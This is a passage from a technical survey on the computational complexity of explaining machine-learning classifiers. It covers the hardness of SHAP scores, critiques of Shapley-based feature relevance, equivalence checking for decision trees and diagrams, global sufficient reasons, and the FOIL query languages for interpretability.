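Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data the two features are always equal and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the instance (1,1), interventional SHAP gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0. Conditional SHAP gives each 1/4, because either feature determines the other. Interventional SHAP credits only features the model uses, while conditional SHAP can also credit features that help predict the model's output.

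Marzouk and colleagues worked out how hard each version is for different kinds of data. Their results for single decision trees, which are the same for linear regression, are:

| Version | Independent features | Cases from a dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | P | P | P |
| Interventional | P | P | P |
| Conditional | P | NP-hard | #P-hard |

A *hidden Markov model* generates the features one after another from a changing hidden state. It can represent independent features and any finite dataset, so the positive results in the last column cover those cases too. The table covers linear regression, which outputs the sum, but for a perceptron even the problem in the first column is hard.

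Conditional SHAP is hard because of the data, so choosing a more transparent model would not help. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard even for a model that returns one of its features, if the data follow a naive Bayes distribution. When the data are a list of cases, the problem is #P-hard, although one pass through the list is enough to compute the model's average output.

The conditional and interventional versions of Shapley scores are easy to confuse, as the popular program TreeSHAP shows. The TreeSHAP paper describes a polynomial-time algorithm for trees, but both Arenas and colleagues and Van den Broeck and colleagues note that the algorithm is not correct as stated. Van den Broeck and colleagues add that no correction could make it compute exact conditional scores on a dataset in polynomial time, unless #P problems can be solved in polynomial time. Marzouk and colleagues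 describe TreeSHAP as a method for the interventional version, which is tractable, so anyone who reads its output as conditional scores is misinterpreting it.

### Can an irrelevant feature get the highest score?

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to Shapley values for a more basic reason than speed, which is that they can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is *irrelevant* if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are rules for which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

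A bank's rule for payments can show the same effect. The bank approves small payments automatically and approves large ones only if they pass three checks. Let x₁ be 1 for a large payment, and let x₂, x₃ and x₄ be 1 for each check passed. Now take a large payment that passes all three checks. The three passes guarantee approval, and no smaller set of facts does. The size of the payment is irrelevant, since it appears in no minimal reason and changing it would not affect the answer, alone or as part of any minimal change. With independent and evenly split features, the SHAP scores are:

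| Feature | In a minimal reason? | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (large payment) | no | −17/64 |
| x₂, x₃, x₄ (checks passed) | yes | 15/64 each |

So the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value, even though the model is simple. The rule can be written as a tree with four tests or as a perceptron with weights −3, 1, 1 and 1 and threshold 0.

Such cases also occur outside invented rules. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with feature relevance on a number of datasets and plots instances where an irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one. The problem doesn't affect every instance. In one from the parity5+5 dataset, the only irrelevant feature scored below several relevant ones.

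One could defend the score of −17/64 by arguing that large payments are approved less often, so the size of this one counted against it and should have a negative score. On this view, SHAP scores measure how each fact shifts the average answer, while relevance concerns what guarantees the answer, so the two need not agree. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects the appeal to the sign because the irrelevant feature in its example plays no role either in fixing the prediction or in changing it.

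The reply seems right about what the numbers mean, but it doesn't justify how people often use them. A list of "most important features" sorted by absolute score would put the size of the payment first, and a customer who read it might look for the cause of the decision in the wrong place. *Unifying Formal Explanations* also raises a more practical complaint, citing evidence that people often find additive scores hard to interpret and that sufficient and contrastive reasons are more helpful for predicting a model's answers.

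Another response is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. If a set of features has value 1 when it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, irrelevant features always get 0. In the payment example, each check gets 1/3. For the perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, this gives the voting values of 1/2 and 1/6 again, because setting every absent feature to 0 is the worst case for acceptance. Like the voting values, these values are hard to compute for perceptrons in general.

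### Nearly sufficient reasons for perceptrons

The shares that make up a SHAP score also determine whether a reason is nearly sufficient. When features are evenly split, sorting them finds the best k features to keep, but not how large k has to be. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can always find the exact length of a shortest nearly sufficient reason, unless #P problems can be solved in polynomial time.

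Their sampling method therefore solves a relaxed problem. The user gives a target share δ and a tolerance ε, and the program may use any target between δ − ε and δ + ε, as long as it returns a shortest reason for that target. For the instance (1,1,1,0) and the same perceptron, keeping no features preserves the answer in 1/2 of completions, keeping x₁ in 7/8, and keeping x₁ and x₂ in all of them. If the user asks for exactly 7/8, the true share for x₁ equals the target, so sampling can't reliably show whether x₁ is enough. A random target between 0.8 and 0.95 will probably be far enough from 7/8 for the samples to show which is larger. The program then returns x₁ if the target is below 7/8 and both features if it is above.

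The shares can only rise as k grows, so the program finds the right k by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. For d features and a failure probability of γ, the time is roughly proportional to d/(ε²γ²). In the earlier example with 500 features, each halving step takes more than a hundred million random completions.

The tolerance can be applied below or above δ. An applicant who mainly wants a short reason can have the program pick a target between δ − ε and δ, which never gives a longer reason than δ itself would. A bank that promises a share of at least δ, perhaps to meet a legal requirement, can use the range from δ to δ + ε. However, Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that a slight increase in the target can make the shortest reason longer by a factor of nearly √d.

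The ranking by importance can fail when features have different probabilities. But dropping one feature at a time still finds a *minimal* nearly sufficient reason for a perceptron with any independent features, provided the shares are known. On trees, the same approach can stop at a reason that isn't minimal, because shrinking it further would require dropping several features at once. This doesn't happen with a perceptron because each feature always pushes the sum in the same direction. Whatever else the reason contains, keeping a feature with positive importance never lowers the share, and keeping one with negative importance never raises it. So if some smaller set inside the current reason reaches δ, the program can drop a single feature and still reach δ.

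## Questions about the whole model

The fourth feature never changes the output of a perceptron with weights 2, 2, 2 and 1 and threshold 4. The first three features contribute a total of 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 1 to a total of 0 or 2 still leaves it below 4. The model therefore accepts an instance exactly when at least two of the first three features are 1.

This is a fact about all sixteen instances, so an explanation of a single decision can't establish it. An auditor may need facts of this kind, such as whether an applicant's sex ever changes a loan decision, or whether a rewritten model still gives the same answer as the old one in every case. A feature *matters* if flipping it alone changes the answer for at least one instance.

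### Idle weights and Subset Sum

Suppose all the weights are positive whole numbers and the threshold is t. Flipping a feature of weight w changes the answer exactly when the other features add up to at least t − w but less than t. For the fourth feature above, that range contains only 3, and no selection of 2s adds up to 3.

For a feature of weight 1, the range contains only t − 1. The feature therefore matters exactly when some of the other weights add up to t − 1, and deciding whether they do is the Subset Sum problem. For example, in a perceptron with weights 3, 5, 9 and 1, selections from the first three weights can add up to 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 or 17. If the threshold is 12, the last feature never matters, because no selection adds up to 11. If the threshold is 13, it matters when the first and third features are 1 and the second is 0.

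Bassan and colleagues use essentially this construction, with an extra weight of ½, to prove that deciding whether a feature never matters is coNP-complete for perceptrons. One instance is enough to prove that a feature matters, but there may be no short proof that it never does. Luxembourg's useless vote in the European Economic Community was an easy case of the same problem.

Deciding whether two perceptrons are equal is just as hard. If we change only the weight of the last feature, setting it to 0, the new perceptron agrees with the old one on every instance exactly when the last feature never affects the old one's output. A fast test of equality would therefore solve Subset Sum quickly. The problem is also in coNP, since a single instance on which two perceptrons disagree proves that they are different, so it is coNP-complete.

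As with counting, large weights make the problem hard. If the weights are small, the table from the counting method shows at once whether any sum falls in the critical range.

It is also easy to check whether a feature matters for *every* instance. In a perceptron, a feature does so only if it determines the answer by itself, as the first feature does with weights 5, 1 and 1 and threshold 4. A program can check this by comparing the threshold with the largest and smallest sums the other features can produce. For neural networks with several layers, the same question is coNP-complete, according to Bassan and colleagues.

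### Comparing two trees leaf by leaf

For any kind of model, a feature has no effect on the output if and only if the model with that feature fixed at 0 agrees on every input with the model with it fixed at 1. A method for checking whether two models are equivalent can therefore also find features that have no effect, as long as fixing a feature leaves a model of the same kind.

*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) describes a simple method for checking whether two decision trees always give the same answer, and proves it correct. The method pairs each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other and skips pairs with the same answer. For each remaining pair, it checks whether the paths to the two leaves conflict, meaning that they require different values of some feature. If they don't conflict, some instance follows both paths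 and gets different answers from the two trees. If the paths conflict in every remaining pair, the trees always give the same answer.

Consider the earlier tree for the two-of-three rule and a second tree that tests x₃ before x₂ when x₁ is 1:

| First tree: path | Answer | Second tree: path | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 0 |
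| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 1 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 1 |

Each tree has three leaves for each answer, so there are 18 pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that give different answers. In every pair, the paths to the two leaves conflict. For example, the first tree's last path and the second tree's fourth path require incompatible values of x₂.

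The number of pairs is at most the product of the two trees' leaf counts, or a million for two trees with 1,000 leaves each, so the method takes polynomial time. It also works for numerical tests, where the program checks whether two ranges overlap. For example, a path that requires an age over 60 conflicts with one that requires an age of 40 or under.

To check whether a feature matters in a single tree, the program searches for two leaves with different answers whose paths conflict only on that feature. The first tree has such a pair at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 and x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, so x₁ matters. A feature can appear in a tree and never matter if the subtrees on both sides of its test have different shapes but compute the same function, which a reader can easily miss.

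### Comparing two diagrams

The leaf-by-leaf method can be too slow for diagrams whose branches merge, because they may have exponentially many paths.

If two ordered diagrams test the features in the same order, a program can instead simplify both and see whether they become identical. It applies two rules until neither applies any more:

- if two nodes test the same feature and have the same branches, merge them
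- if both branches of a node lead to the same place, delete the node

Bryant proved in 1986 that, for a given order of features, every function has exactly one fully simplified diagram. Two models therefore compute the same function exactly when their simplified diagrams, built with the same feature order, match node for node.

The simplified diagram also shows which features matter, because it tests only features that can change the answer. For example, a diagram that tracks the running sum of the perceptron with weights 2, 2, 2 and 1 tests x₄ last. Both branches of every x₄ test lead to the same answer, so the second rule deletes these tests, leaving the four-node diagram for the two-of-three rule.

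According to Darwiche and Marquis, checking whether two ordered diagrams compute the same function takes polynomial time, even if they use different orders. For FBDDs, they knew of no polynomial-time method and no proof that the problem is coNP-hard. They considered a fast method unlikely because researchers had studied the problem intensively without finding one.

There is, however, a fast test that uses random numbers, which Blum, Chandra and Wegman published in 1980. It is a variant of the counting pass with weighted averages, where r is the probability that the tested feature is 1:

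value(node) = (1 − r) × value(0 branch) + r × value(1 branch)

Blum, Chandra and Wegman's idea amounts to using this formula with numbers that are not probabilities. Suppose we choose 2, 3 and 5 for x₁, x₂ and x₃. For the two-of-three diagram, the pass gives:

| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D (tests x₃) | −4 × 0 + 5 × 1 | 5 |
| B (tests x₂) | −2 × 0 + 3 × 5 | 15 |
| C (tests x₂) | −2 × 5 + 3 × 1 | −7 |
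| A (root, tests x₁) | −1 × 15 + 2 × (−7) | −29 |

The second tree above, which tests x₃ before x₂ when x₁ is 1, also gives −29. The rule "x₁ is 1, or both x₂ and x₃ are 1" gives −13, so it must be a different function.

The value at the root is a polynomial in the chosen numbers, here x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃. Since no path tests a feature twice, no feature is raised to a power above one, and such a polynomial is fully determined by its values when all the features are 0 or 1. Equal models therefore always get equal values. Different models have different polynomials, but these can still agree at some points. If there are n features and the program draws each number at random from 1 to m, two different models get the same value with probability at most n/m. With 30 features and numbers up to 30,000, that is at most one in a thousand, and three independent runs reduce it to at most one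 in a billion.

The test fails for diagrams that may check a feature twice. The earlier diagram with nodes P and Q always outputs 0, but its polynomial is x₁(1 − x₁). This equals 0 when x₁ is 0 or 1, but −2 when x₁ is 2, so the program would wrongly report that the diagram sometimes outputs 1.

Equality of FBDDs is also unlikely to be coNP-complete, because the random test would then give every problem in NP a fast randomised method. In practice, someone checking models can treat an error rate of one in a billion as certainty.

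### Do two models ever accept the same instance?

Suppose a bank wants to know whether any applicant would pass both of two fraud filters. This sounds similar to testing equality, but for FBDDs it is NP-complete. One can prove this by adapting the construction that turned a formula into an unrestricted diagram. That diagram could test the same feature several times. To avoid this, we give each appearance of a feature in the formula its own copy and split the work between two diagrams:

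- one checks that every clause holds, testing each copy once
- the other checks that all copies of the same feature have the same value

Both diagrams are small and read-once, and they accept a common instance exactly when the original formula has a solution. For the formula "x₁ and not x₁", with a and b as the copies of x₁, the first diagram accepts only a = 1, b = 0, and the second accepts only instances where a and b are equal. They accept no common instance because the formula has no solution.

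Both diagrams are ordered, but their orders generally differ. The first goes through the copies clause by clause, and the second feature by feature. If both could use the same order, a program could run them side by side, tracking which pair of nodes an instance reaches. This would be fast, because the number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes.

The random test doesn't help here. The instances accepted by both models correspond to the product of their two polynomials, which contains squares.

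Checking whether one FBDD accepts everything that another accepts is equally hard. A bank might want to check this if it has promised that its new model will approve everyone the old one approved. The promise fails if the old model accepts some applicant whom the new one refuses. Swapping "accept" and "refuse" at the new model's leaves turns the search for such an applicant into a search for an instance that both diagrams accept.

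| Question | Trees | Ordered diagrams with the same order | FBDDs | Perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two models equal? | P | P | Fast with random numbers | coNP-complete |
| Does a feature never matter? | P | P | Fast with random numbers | coNP-complete |
| Do two models accept a common instance? | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Answering the last question for trees only requires searching for two accepting leaves whose paths don't conflict, but the question is hard for perceptrons, by the earlier Subset Sum argument about pairs of perceptrons.

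### Features that suffice for every input

A sufficient reason fixes the answer for one instance. Bassan and colleagues define a **global sufficient reason** as a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every instance. Anyone who knows the values of these features can always work out the model's answer. For the perceptron with weights 2, 2, 2 and 1, the first three features are a global sufficient reason. Two of them are enough to explain any single decision, but which two depends on the instance, so no fixed pair works for every instance.

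Bassan and colleagues relate these global reasons to local ones through a duality. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose modification can change the prediction. A global sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every contrastive reason of every instance, since otherwise changing features outside the set could change some prediction. Likewise, a *global contrastive reason* is a set of features whose modification can change the prediction for every instance, so it must contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason of every instance. For the two-of-three rule, any two features form a global contrastive reason, because choosing new values for them can reverse the prediction for any instance.

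Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of the features that matter. This is unusual because most hitting set problems have many minimal solutions, like the 459 trillion minimal reasons in the lending example.

If a feature matters, flipping it changes the answer for some instance, so every global sufficient reason must include it. If two instances agree on all the features that matter, we can turn one into the other by flipping the remaining features one at a time, and none of these flips changes the answer. The features that matter therefore form a global sufficient reason, and it is the only minimal one.

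This also means that an example Bassan and colleagues use to illustrate the duality can't come from a real model, though the theorem is unaffected. They suppose that the contrastive reasons over all instances are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and give {2, 4} as the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them. But if changing features 1 and 2 together alters an answer, then changing them one at a time must alter the answer at one of the two steps, so {1} or {2} would also be on the list.

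A program can find the global reason by starting with all features and dropping each one that isn't needed. Unlike for a single decision, the order in which it checks the features doesn't affect the result.

### Is one input harder than all inputs?

Bassan and colleagues found that a question about every input is harder than the same question about one input for some models but not for others. The next table gives the results for trees and perceptrons.

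| Question | Tree, one input | Tree, all inputs | Perceptron, one input | Perceptron, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Are some k features sufficient? | NP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete |

For a linear classifier, finding a sufficient set of features is harder when the set must work for every input than when it must work for only one. For one input, the distance between the sum and the threshold is known, so sorting the features is enough. Across all inputs, that distance varies, and the program has to work out which sums are possible. In the Subset Sum construction, the added feature of weight 1 is unnecessary if no selection of the numbers adds up to the target. If one does, every feature matters, and no smaller set is sufficient. A program that could determine whether all but one of the features are sufficient could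 therefore solve Subset Sum.

Bassan and colleagues think this supports the view in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a linear classifier's weights can help to interpret single decisions but may not help to interpret the classifier's overall behaviour.

For a decision tree, choosing a sufficient set of features is harder for one input than for all inputs together. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, but only one minimal set is sufficient for all inputs, and comparing pairs of leaves shows which features belong to it.

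For neural networks with several layers, as for trees, deciding whether some set of k features is sufficient is harder for one input than for all inputs. Both versions are harder than they are for trees: the question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for one input and coNP-complete for all inputs. Perceptrons and multilayer networks are therefore in the same complexity class on the global versions of both questions in the table, and hidden layers make only the local versions harder.

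Bassan and colleagues state their results on trees as results for all FBDDs, but their global algorithms go through pairs of paths, which is fast only for trees. A fast algorithm for all FBDDs would settle the open problem about equality, because we can join any two FBDDs under a new root that tests a new feature and leads to one diagram if it is 0 and to the other if it is 1. The new feature has no effect on the output if and only if the two diagrams are equal. A program that uses random numbers can still quickly find which features matter in an FBDD.

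The same distinction affects their conclusion that, in trees as well as in neural networks, recognising an irrelevant feature (one that appears in no minimal reason) is harder for one input than for all inputs. The one-input version is hard for FBDDs. In a tree, both versions are fast, because a program can quickly list the minimal changes for an input, and every feature outside that list is irrelevant.

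Under the strict definition, a global sufficient reason must include any feature that matters for even one instance. *Unifying Formal Explanations* points out that such a reason often contains nearly all the features, so it is not very informative. The remedy is again to accept a set of features that usually fixes the answer. In the global version, the share of completions that keep the answer must average at least δ over all instances.

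Keeping one more feature never lowers the share averaged over all instances, which removes an obstacle that made the local problem hard. For a single instance the share can fall, as it did for the rule that outputs 1 unless exactly two of three features are 1. The next table compares that rule's shares for (1,1,1) with its averages over all eight instances.

| Features kept | Share for (1,1,1) | Average over all instances |
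|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| any one | 1/2 | 18/32 |
| any two | 1/2 | 20/32 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Learning that x₁ = 1 makes the answer for (1,1,1) less predictable, but learning the value of x₁ makes answers more predictable on average. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, for any model, adding a feature never lowers this average predictability. Dropping features one at a time therefore always ends at a minimal set, and for a tree with independent features this takes polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues had shown that the same problem for a single input is NP-hard. The minimal set is no longer unique once δ is below 1, and some models have exponentially many minimal sets.

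### Trees that look different but always agree

Checking whether two trees compute the same function is useful because learning programs often produce several trees for one function. Hayden McTavish and four colleagues call such trees *predictively equivalent* in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*. Their simplest example is the rule "x₁ and x₂ are both 1", which one tree computes by testing x₁ first and another by testing x₂ first. Neither order is better justified, but the choice affects how people use the tree.

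**Missing values.** If x₂ is 0, the function's value is 0 whatever the value of x₁. When x₁ is unknown, a program that follows the second tree still returns 0 immediately, but one that follows the first tree cannot get past the root, which tests x₁.

**Feature importance.** Gini importance, a common measure, scores each feature by how much its tests reduce the mixture of classes, defined as the probability that two randomly chosen cases belong to different classes. If the features are independent and each is evenly split, this probability is 3/8 at the root. Testing x₁ first reduces it to an average of 1/4, and testing x₂ then reduces it to zero. So x₂ scores twice as high as x₁, although the rule treats them identically. In the tree that tests x₂ first, x₁ scores twice as high. SHAP scores don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function the tree computes.

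In medicine, one test may be a simple question and another an expensive scan. A doctor who follows the tree from the root may order the scan first, even when the cheaper test would have been enough to decide the case.

The effect on importance gets worse when researchers average over many trees. Some programs list the whole *Rashomon set*, which contains every tree whose score is close to the best one, where the score combines errors with a penalty for each leaf. Averaging a feature's importance over this set is meant to make the result less dependent on one arbitrary tree. But a function that can be written as a tree in fifty ways then counts fifty times. McTavish and colleagues measured the duplication on four datasets:

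| Dataset | Trees in the set | Without trivial redundancies | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting a coupon) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

At most about a fifth of the trees in each set were different functions, and for the coupon data only one in twelve.

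To remove duplicates, McTavish and colleagues use the Quine–McCluskey method from the 1950s to turn each tree into a shortest formula of alternative conditions joined by "or". They do this for both answers and compare the formulas. The formulas contain no unnecessary conditions, and they also allow a prediction whenever the known values guarantee one.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev raised two objections to this method. The first is that it can take exponential time and memory, because it starts by listing all minimal reasons for each answer. They built trees from pairs of main and backup checks, like those in the earlier screening example, and the number of minimal reasons in these trees doubles with each added pair.

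Their other objection is that a program may report that two equal trees are different, because a function can have more than one shortest formula. For example, "the three features are not all equal" can be written as "x₁ but not x₂, or x₂ but not x₃, or x₃ but not x₁", or with all three comparisons reversed. The error can occur if the program chooses differently between such formulas on different runs. The program can't report that two different trees are equal. McTavish and colleagues had required sorted inputs and a deterministic program, which rules out the error, and reported that they had checked the software they used. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that nobody has formally proved the software to be deterministic, but they don't report a case in which it gave a wrong result.

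The leaf-by-leaf comparison avoids both problems. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev timed the two approaches on trees designed to be difficult for the formula method:

| Nodes in the tree | Features | Building the shortest formula | Comparing two trees leaf by leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 9 | 0.57 s | |
| 33 | 11 | 40 s | |
| 39 | 13 | 46 min | |
| 45 | 15 | stopped after 42 h | |
| 1,203 | 401 | | 3.7 s |
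| 3,003 | 1,001 | | 57 s |
| 6,003 | 2,001 | | 7.8 min |

In the last column, the second tree was a copy of the first with one leaf changed. Doubling the number of nodes from 3,003 to 6,003 made the comparison about eight times slower, which is consistent with the method's upper bound on running time, the cube of the tree size.

These trees are worst cases. McTavish and colleagues study trees with few leaves and expect their method to be efficient for them. But larger trees occur in practice. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a published tree for diagnosing heart disease that has 161 nodes and 20 numerical features.

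Handling missing values doesn't require a formula either. The known values guarantee an answer exactly when they are a sufficient reason for it. A program can check this in one pass over the tree, which took 0.13 seconds for a tree with 6,003 nodes.

Comparing every pair in a large Rashomon set would still be slow, since 24,052 trees form about 289 million pairs. The random test for FBDDs could reduce this work, because it gives each tree a number that depends only on its function. A program could compute this number once per tree and then sort the trees by it. However, if the trees use several thresholds on the same measurement as separate 0/1 features, the test would treat trees as different even when they disagree only about impossible cases, such as a person who is over 60 but not over 40. The leaf-by-leaf comparison can avoid this by working with the original measurements.

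## Languages for asking any question of a model

So far, every question about a model has needed its own algorithm or hardness proof. In a database, by contrast, a user writes a query in a general language such as SQL, and the system determines how to compute the answer. Since 2021, a group around the computer scientist Marcelo Arenas has been designing similar languages for classifiers. With such a language, a user could ask for a sufficient reason that two applicants share, or for a second reason different from the first, without needing a new program for each question.

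### FOIL

Arenas, Baez and colleagues introduced the first of these languages, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021). Its variables stand for partial instances, including those with no open values. It has two basic statements:

- Pos(x) means that x is a full instance and the model accepts it
- x ⊆ y means that y has all the values of x and perhaps some more, so (1,?,?) ⊆ (1,0,?) is true and (1,?,?) ⊆ (0,0,1) is false

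Users combine these with "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "exactly when" (↔), "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). For example, suppose a bank's model has seven features, of which the fifth is having children and the sixth is being married. This formula is true if the model would accept some married person without children:

∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (?,?,?,?,0,1,?) ⊆ x)

A partial instance is full if nothing more specific exists, so Full(x) is short for ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y). With this abbreviation, "y is a sufficient reason for the answer on x" becomes:

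SR(x, y) = y ⊆ x ∧ Full(x) ∧ ∀z ((Full(z) ∧ y ⊆ z) → (Pos(z) ↔ Pos(x)))

In words, x is a full instance, y keeps some of its values, and every completion z of y gets the same answer as x. For the two-of-three rule, the formula is true of x = (1,0,1) and y = (1,?,1). A minimal sufficient reason needs one more condition:

MSR(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ¬∃z (SR(x, z) ∧ z ⊆ y ∧ z ≠ y)

This means that y is a sufficient reason, and that leaving any more of its values open would stop it from being one.

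FOIL can also express some questions about the whole model. Arenas and colleagues give a formula for a simple kind of bias. The formula is true if there are two instances that differ only in protected features, such as gender or marital status, and get different answers from the model. They note that this definition leaves out many other kinds of unfairness.

### Which formulas a program can evaluate quickly

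The researchers study speed by fixing a formula and letting the model grow. A model with n features has 3ⁿ partial instances, and each ∀ or ∃ ranges over all of them. A fast program therefore has to exploit the model's structure.

This works on every FBDD for formulas that contain only ∃ or only ∀. The formula has a fixed number of variables, so there are a fixed number of ways to choose which variables the model accepts and which are contained in which. For each choice, the program tries the features that could separate the variables that must differ, then looks for an accepting leaf for each variable that must be accepted.

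Such formulas express little, and those that use only ∃ cannot even express Full(x). Suppose two models reject everything, and one has a single feature while the other has two. The partial instances (?), (0) and (1) of the first model relate to one another exactly as (?,?), (0,?) and (1,?) do in the second. Any formula with only ∃ that is true of (0) is therefore also true of (0,?), but (0) is full and (0,?) is not.

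Arenas and colleagues therefore added three built-in statements: Full(x), AllPos(x) and AllNeg(x). The last two mean that the model accepts, or rejects, every completion of x. With these, formulas that use only ∀ can express both sufficient reasons and minimal sufficient reasons. The researchers proved that all formulas in the extended ∃ fragment can be evaluated quickly for a kind of model exactly when two questions can be answered quickly. Both questions start from a partial instance in which some features are fixed, others must stay open, and the rest are free to choose. The first question is whether some choice makes the model accept every completion, and the second is whether some choice makes it reject every completion.

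For a perceptron this is easy. The program gives each free feature the value that raises the sum most, then checks the worst completion of the open ones. For trees it is NP-hard, as a tree built from a logical formula shows. Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)", whose only solution is a = 0, b = 1. The tree has one extra feature for each clause:

| Spine test | If 1 | If 0, the side tree accepts when |
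|---|---|---|
| s₁ | go to s₂ | a = 1 or b = 1 |
| s₂ | go to s₃ | a = 0 or b = 1 |
| s₃ | accept | a = 0 or b = 0 |

Suppose s₁, s₂ and s₃ must stay open, while a and b are free. Between them, the completions reach every side tree, so the model accepts every completion only if a and b satisfy every clause. A program that answered this question quickly would therefore solve any such formula quickly.

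The same tree shows why it is hard to decide whether a partial instance has a *stable* completion, meaning an accepted one whose answer no single flip changes. Suppose the three spine features are fixed at 1 and a and b are left open. The tree accepts all four completions, and flipping a or b never changes the answer because the instance stays on the spine. Flipping a spine feature sends the instance into the side tree for that feature's clause, so a completion is stable only if a and b satisfy all the clauses. Arenas and colleagues used this construction to prove that the question is NP-hard for trees and ordered diagrams, even for trees that test features in the same order on every path. Checking whether a given accepted instance is stable is easy, because it is stable exactly when the minimum change is more than one flip.

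### Each kind of model has its own hard questions

For a perceptron, a program can easily determine whether a partial instance has a stable completion. It sets every open feature to the value that raises the sum, then checks that the sum still reaches the threshold after the most damaging flip. No other completion does better, because adding a positive contribution never lowers the sum that remains after the worst flip. In the perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6, the partial instance (1,1,1,?) has a stable completion, (1,1,1,1). Its sum is 11, and the worst flip leaves 6, which still reaches the threshold.

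The bias formula, by contrast, is harder to check for a perceptron than for a tree. If only one feature is protected, the formula is true exactly when changing that feature can change the model's output. Deciding this for a perceptron is NP-complete, by the Subset Sum argument. For a tree, the formula can be checked quickly by comparing pairs of leaves, however many features are protected.

| Question | Trees | Perceptrons |
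|---|---|---|
| Does a partial instance have a stable, accepted completion? | NP-complete | P |
| Do the protected features ever change a decision? | P | NP-complete |

A tree therefore suits a bank that wants to audit for this kind of bias, while a perceptron suits one that wants to know whether an incomplete application could still become a safe acceptance. Whether either model is tractable depends on the question. Formulas in the same fragment can also differ in difficulty. Some formulas in the fragment that expresses minimal sufficient reasons are hard for trees, but a program can quickly check a minimal sufficient reason on a tree.

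Arenas and colleagues proved that every FOIL formula can be evaluated quickly on ordered diagrams in which each path tests every feature and no feature labels more than a fixed number of nodes, called the *width*. The rule "an odd number of the features are 1" needs a width of only 2 for any number of features, because the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd. But the rule "at least half of the features are 1" requires tracking the count itself, so the width grows with the number of features and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

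### A first prototype

The researchers built a program for formulas whose quantifiers are all ∃ or all ∀. They ran 60 random queries on 24 trees with up to 350 features and 100, 500 or 1,000 leaves. On a personal computer with 2 GB of memory, the queries took 0.21 seconds on average and never more than 2.5 seconds. The number of features affected the time most.

FOIL also has a more readable language built on top of it. One query in this language is whether a tree predicts good grades for any student aged 18 or under who is male or has internet at home. If the tree tests ages against 16 and 24, the program that evaluates the query has to split ages into four ranges, because the query adds a threshold at 18. Translating such a tree into a tree over 0/1 features can make it exponentially larger, so the program produces an FBDD instead. On trees with up to 400 leaves, trained on data about students,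 20 handwritten queries took less than a second each.

### What FOIL cannot express

FOIL cannot compare how many features two partial instances leave open. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) proves that, as a result, no FOIL formula can define a *shortest* sufficient reason, even for decision trees.

The proof uses a rule that accepts an instance if all the features in a first block are 1 or all those in a second block are 1. For the instance with only 1s, each block is a minimal sufficient reason. Both reasons are shortest if each block has 1,000 features, but the second is not if its block has 1,001. A formula whose quantifiers are nested at most six deep cannot distinguish a block of 1,000 from one of 1,001, so it gives the same result for the second block in both cases. Formulas with deeper nesting fail in the same way on larger blocks.

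The theorem covers only shortest reasons. Minimum change also depends on comparing numbers of features. The researchers express it by adding a statement for such comparisons, but they do not prove that FOIL alone can't express it. FOIL can't compute counts or SHAP scores, because a FOIL formula is only true or false. The 2021 paper suggests adding a counting operator for them. It also suggests a separate version of Pos for each model, which would let users compare two models.

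FOIL is too powerful in another respect. For each level of the polynomial hierarchy, Arenas and colleagues found a fixed FOIL formula that is at least as hard to evaluate on trees as every problem in that level. Higher levels contain questions that nest "there is" and "for every" more often. Such questions can be pictured as a game in which two players take turns filling in blocks of features, and the first player wins if the tree accepts the result. FOIL can express that the first player has a winning strategy, and each extra turn makes this harder to decide. The exception is a final turn by the second player, which does not make it harder because one pass over the tree shows whether it accepts every way of filling in the last block.

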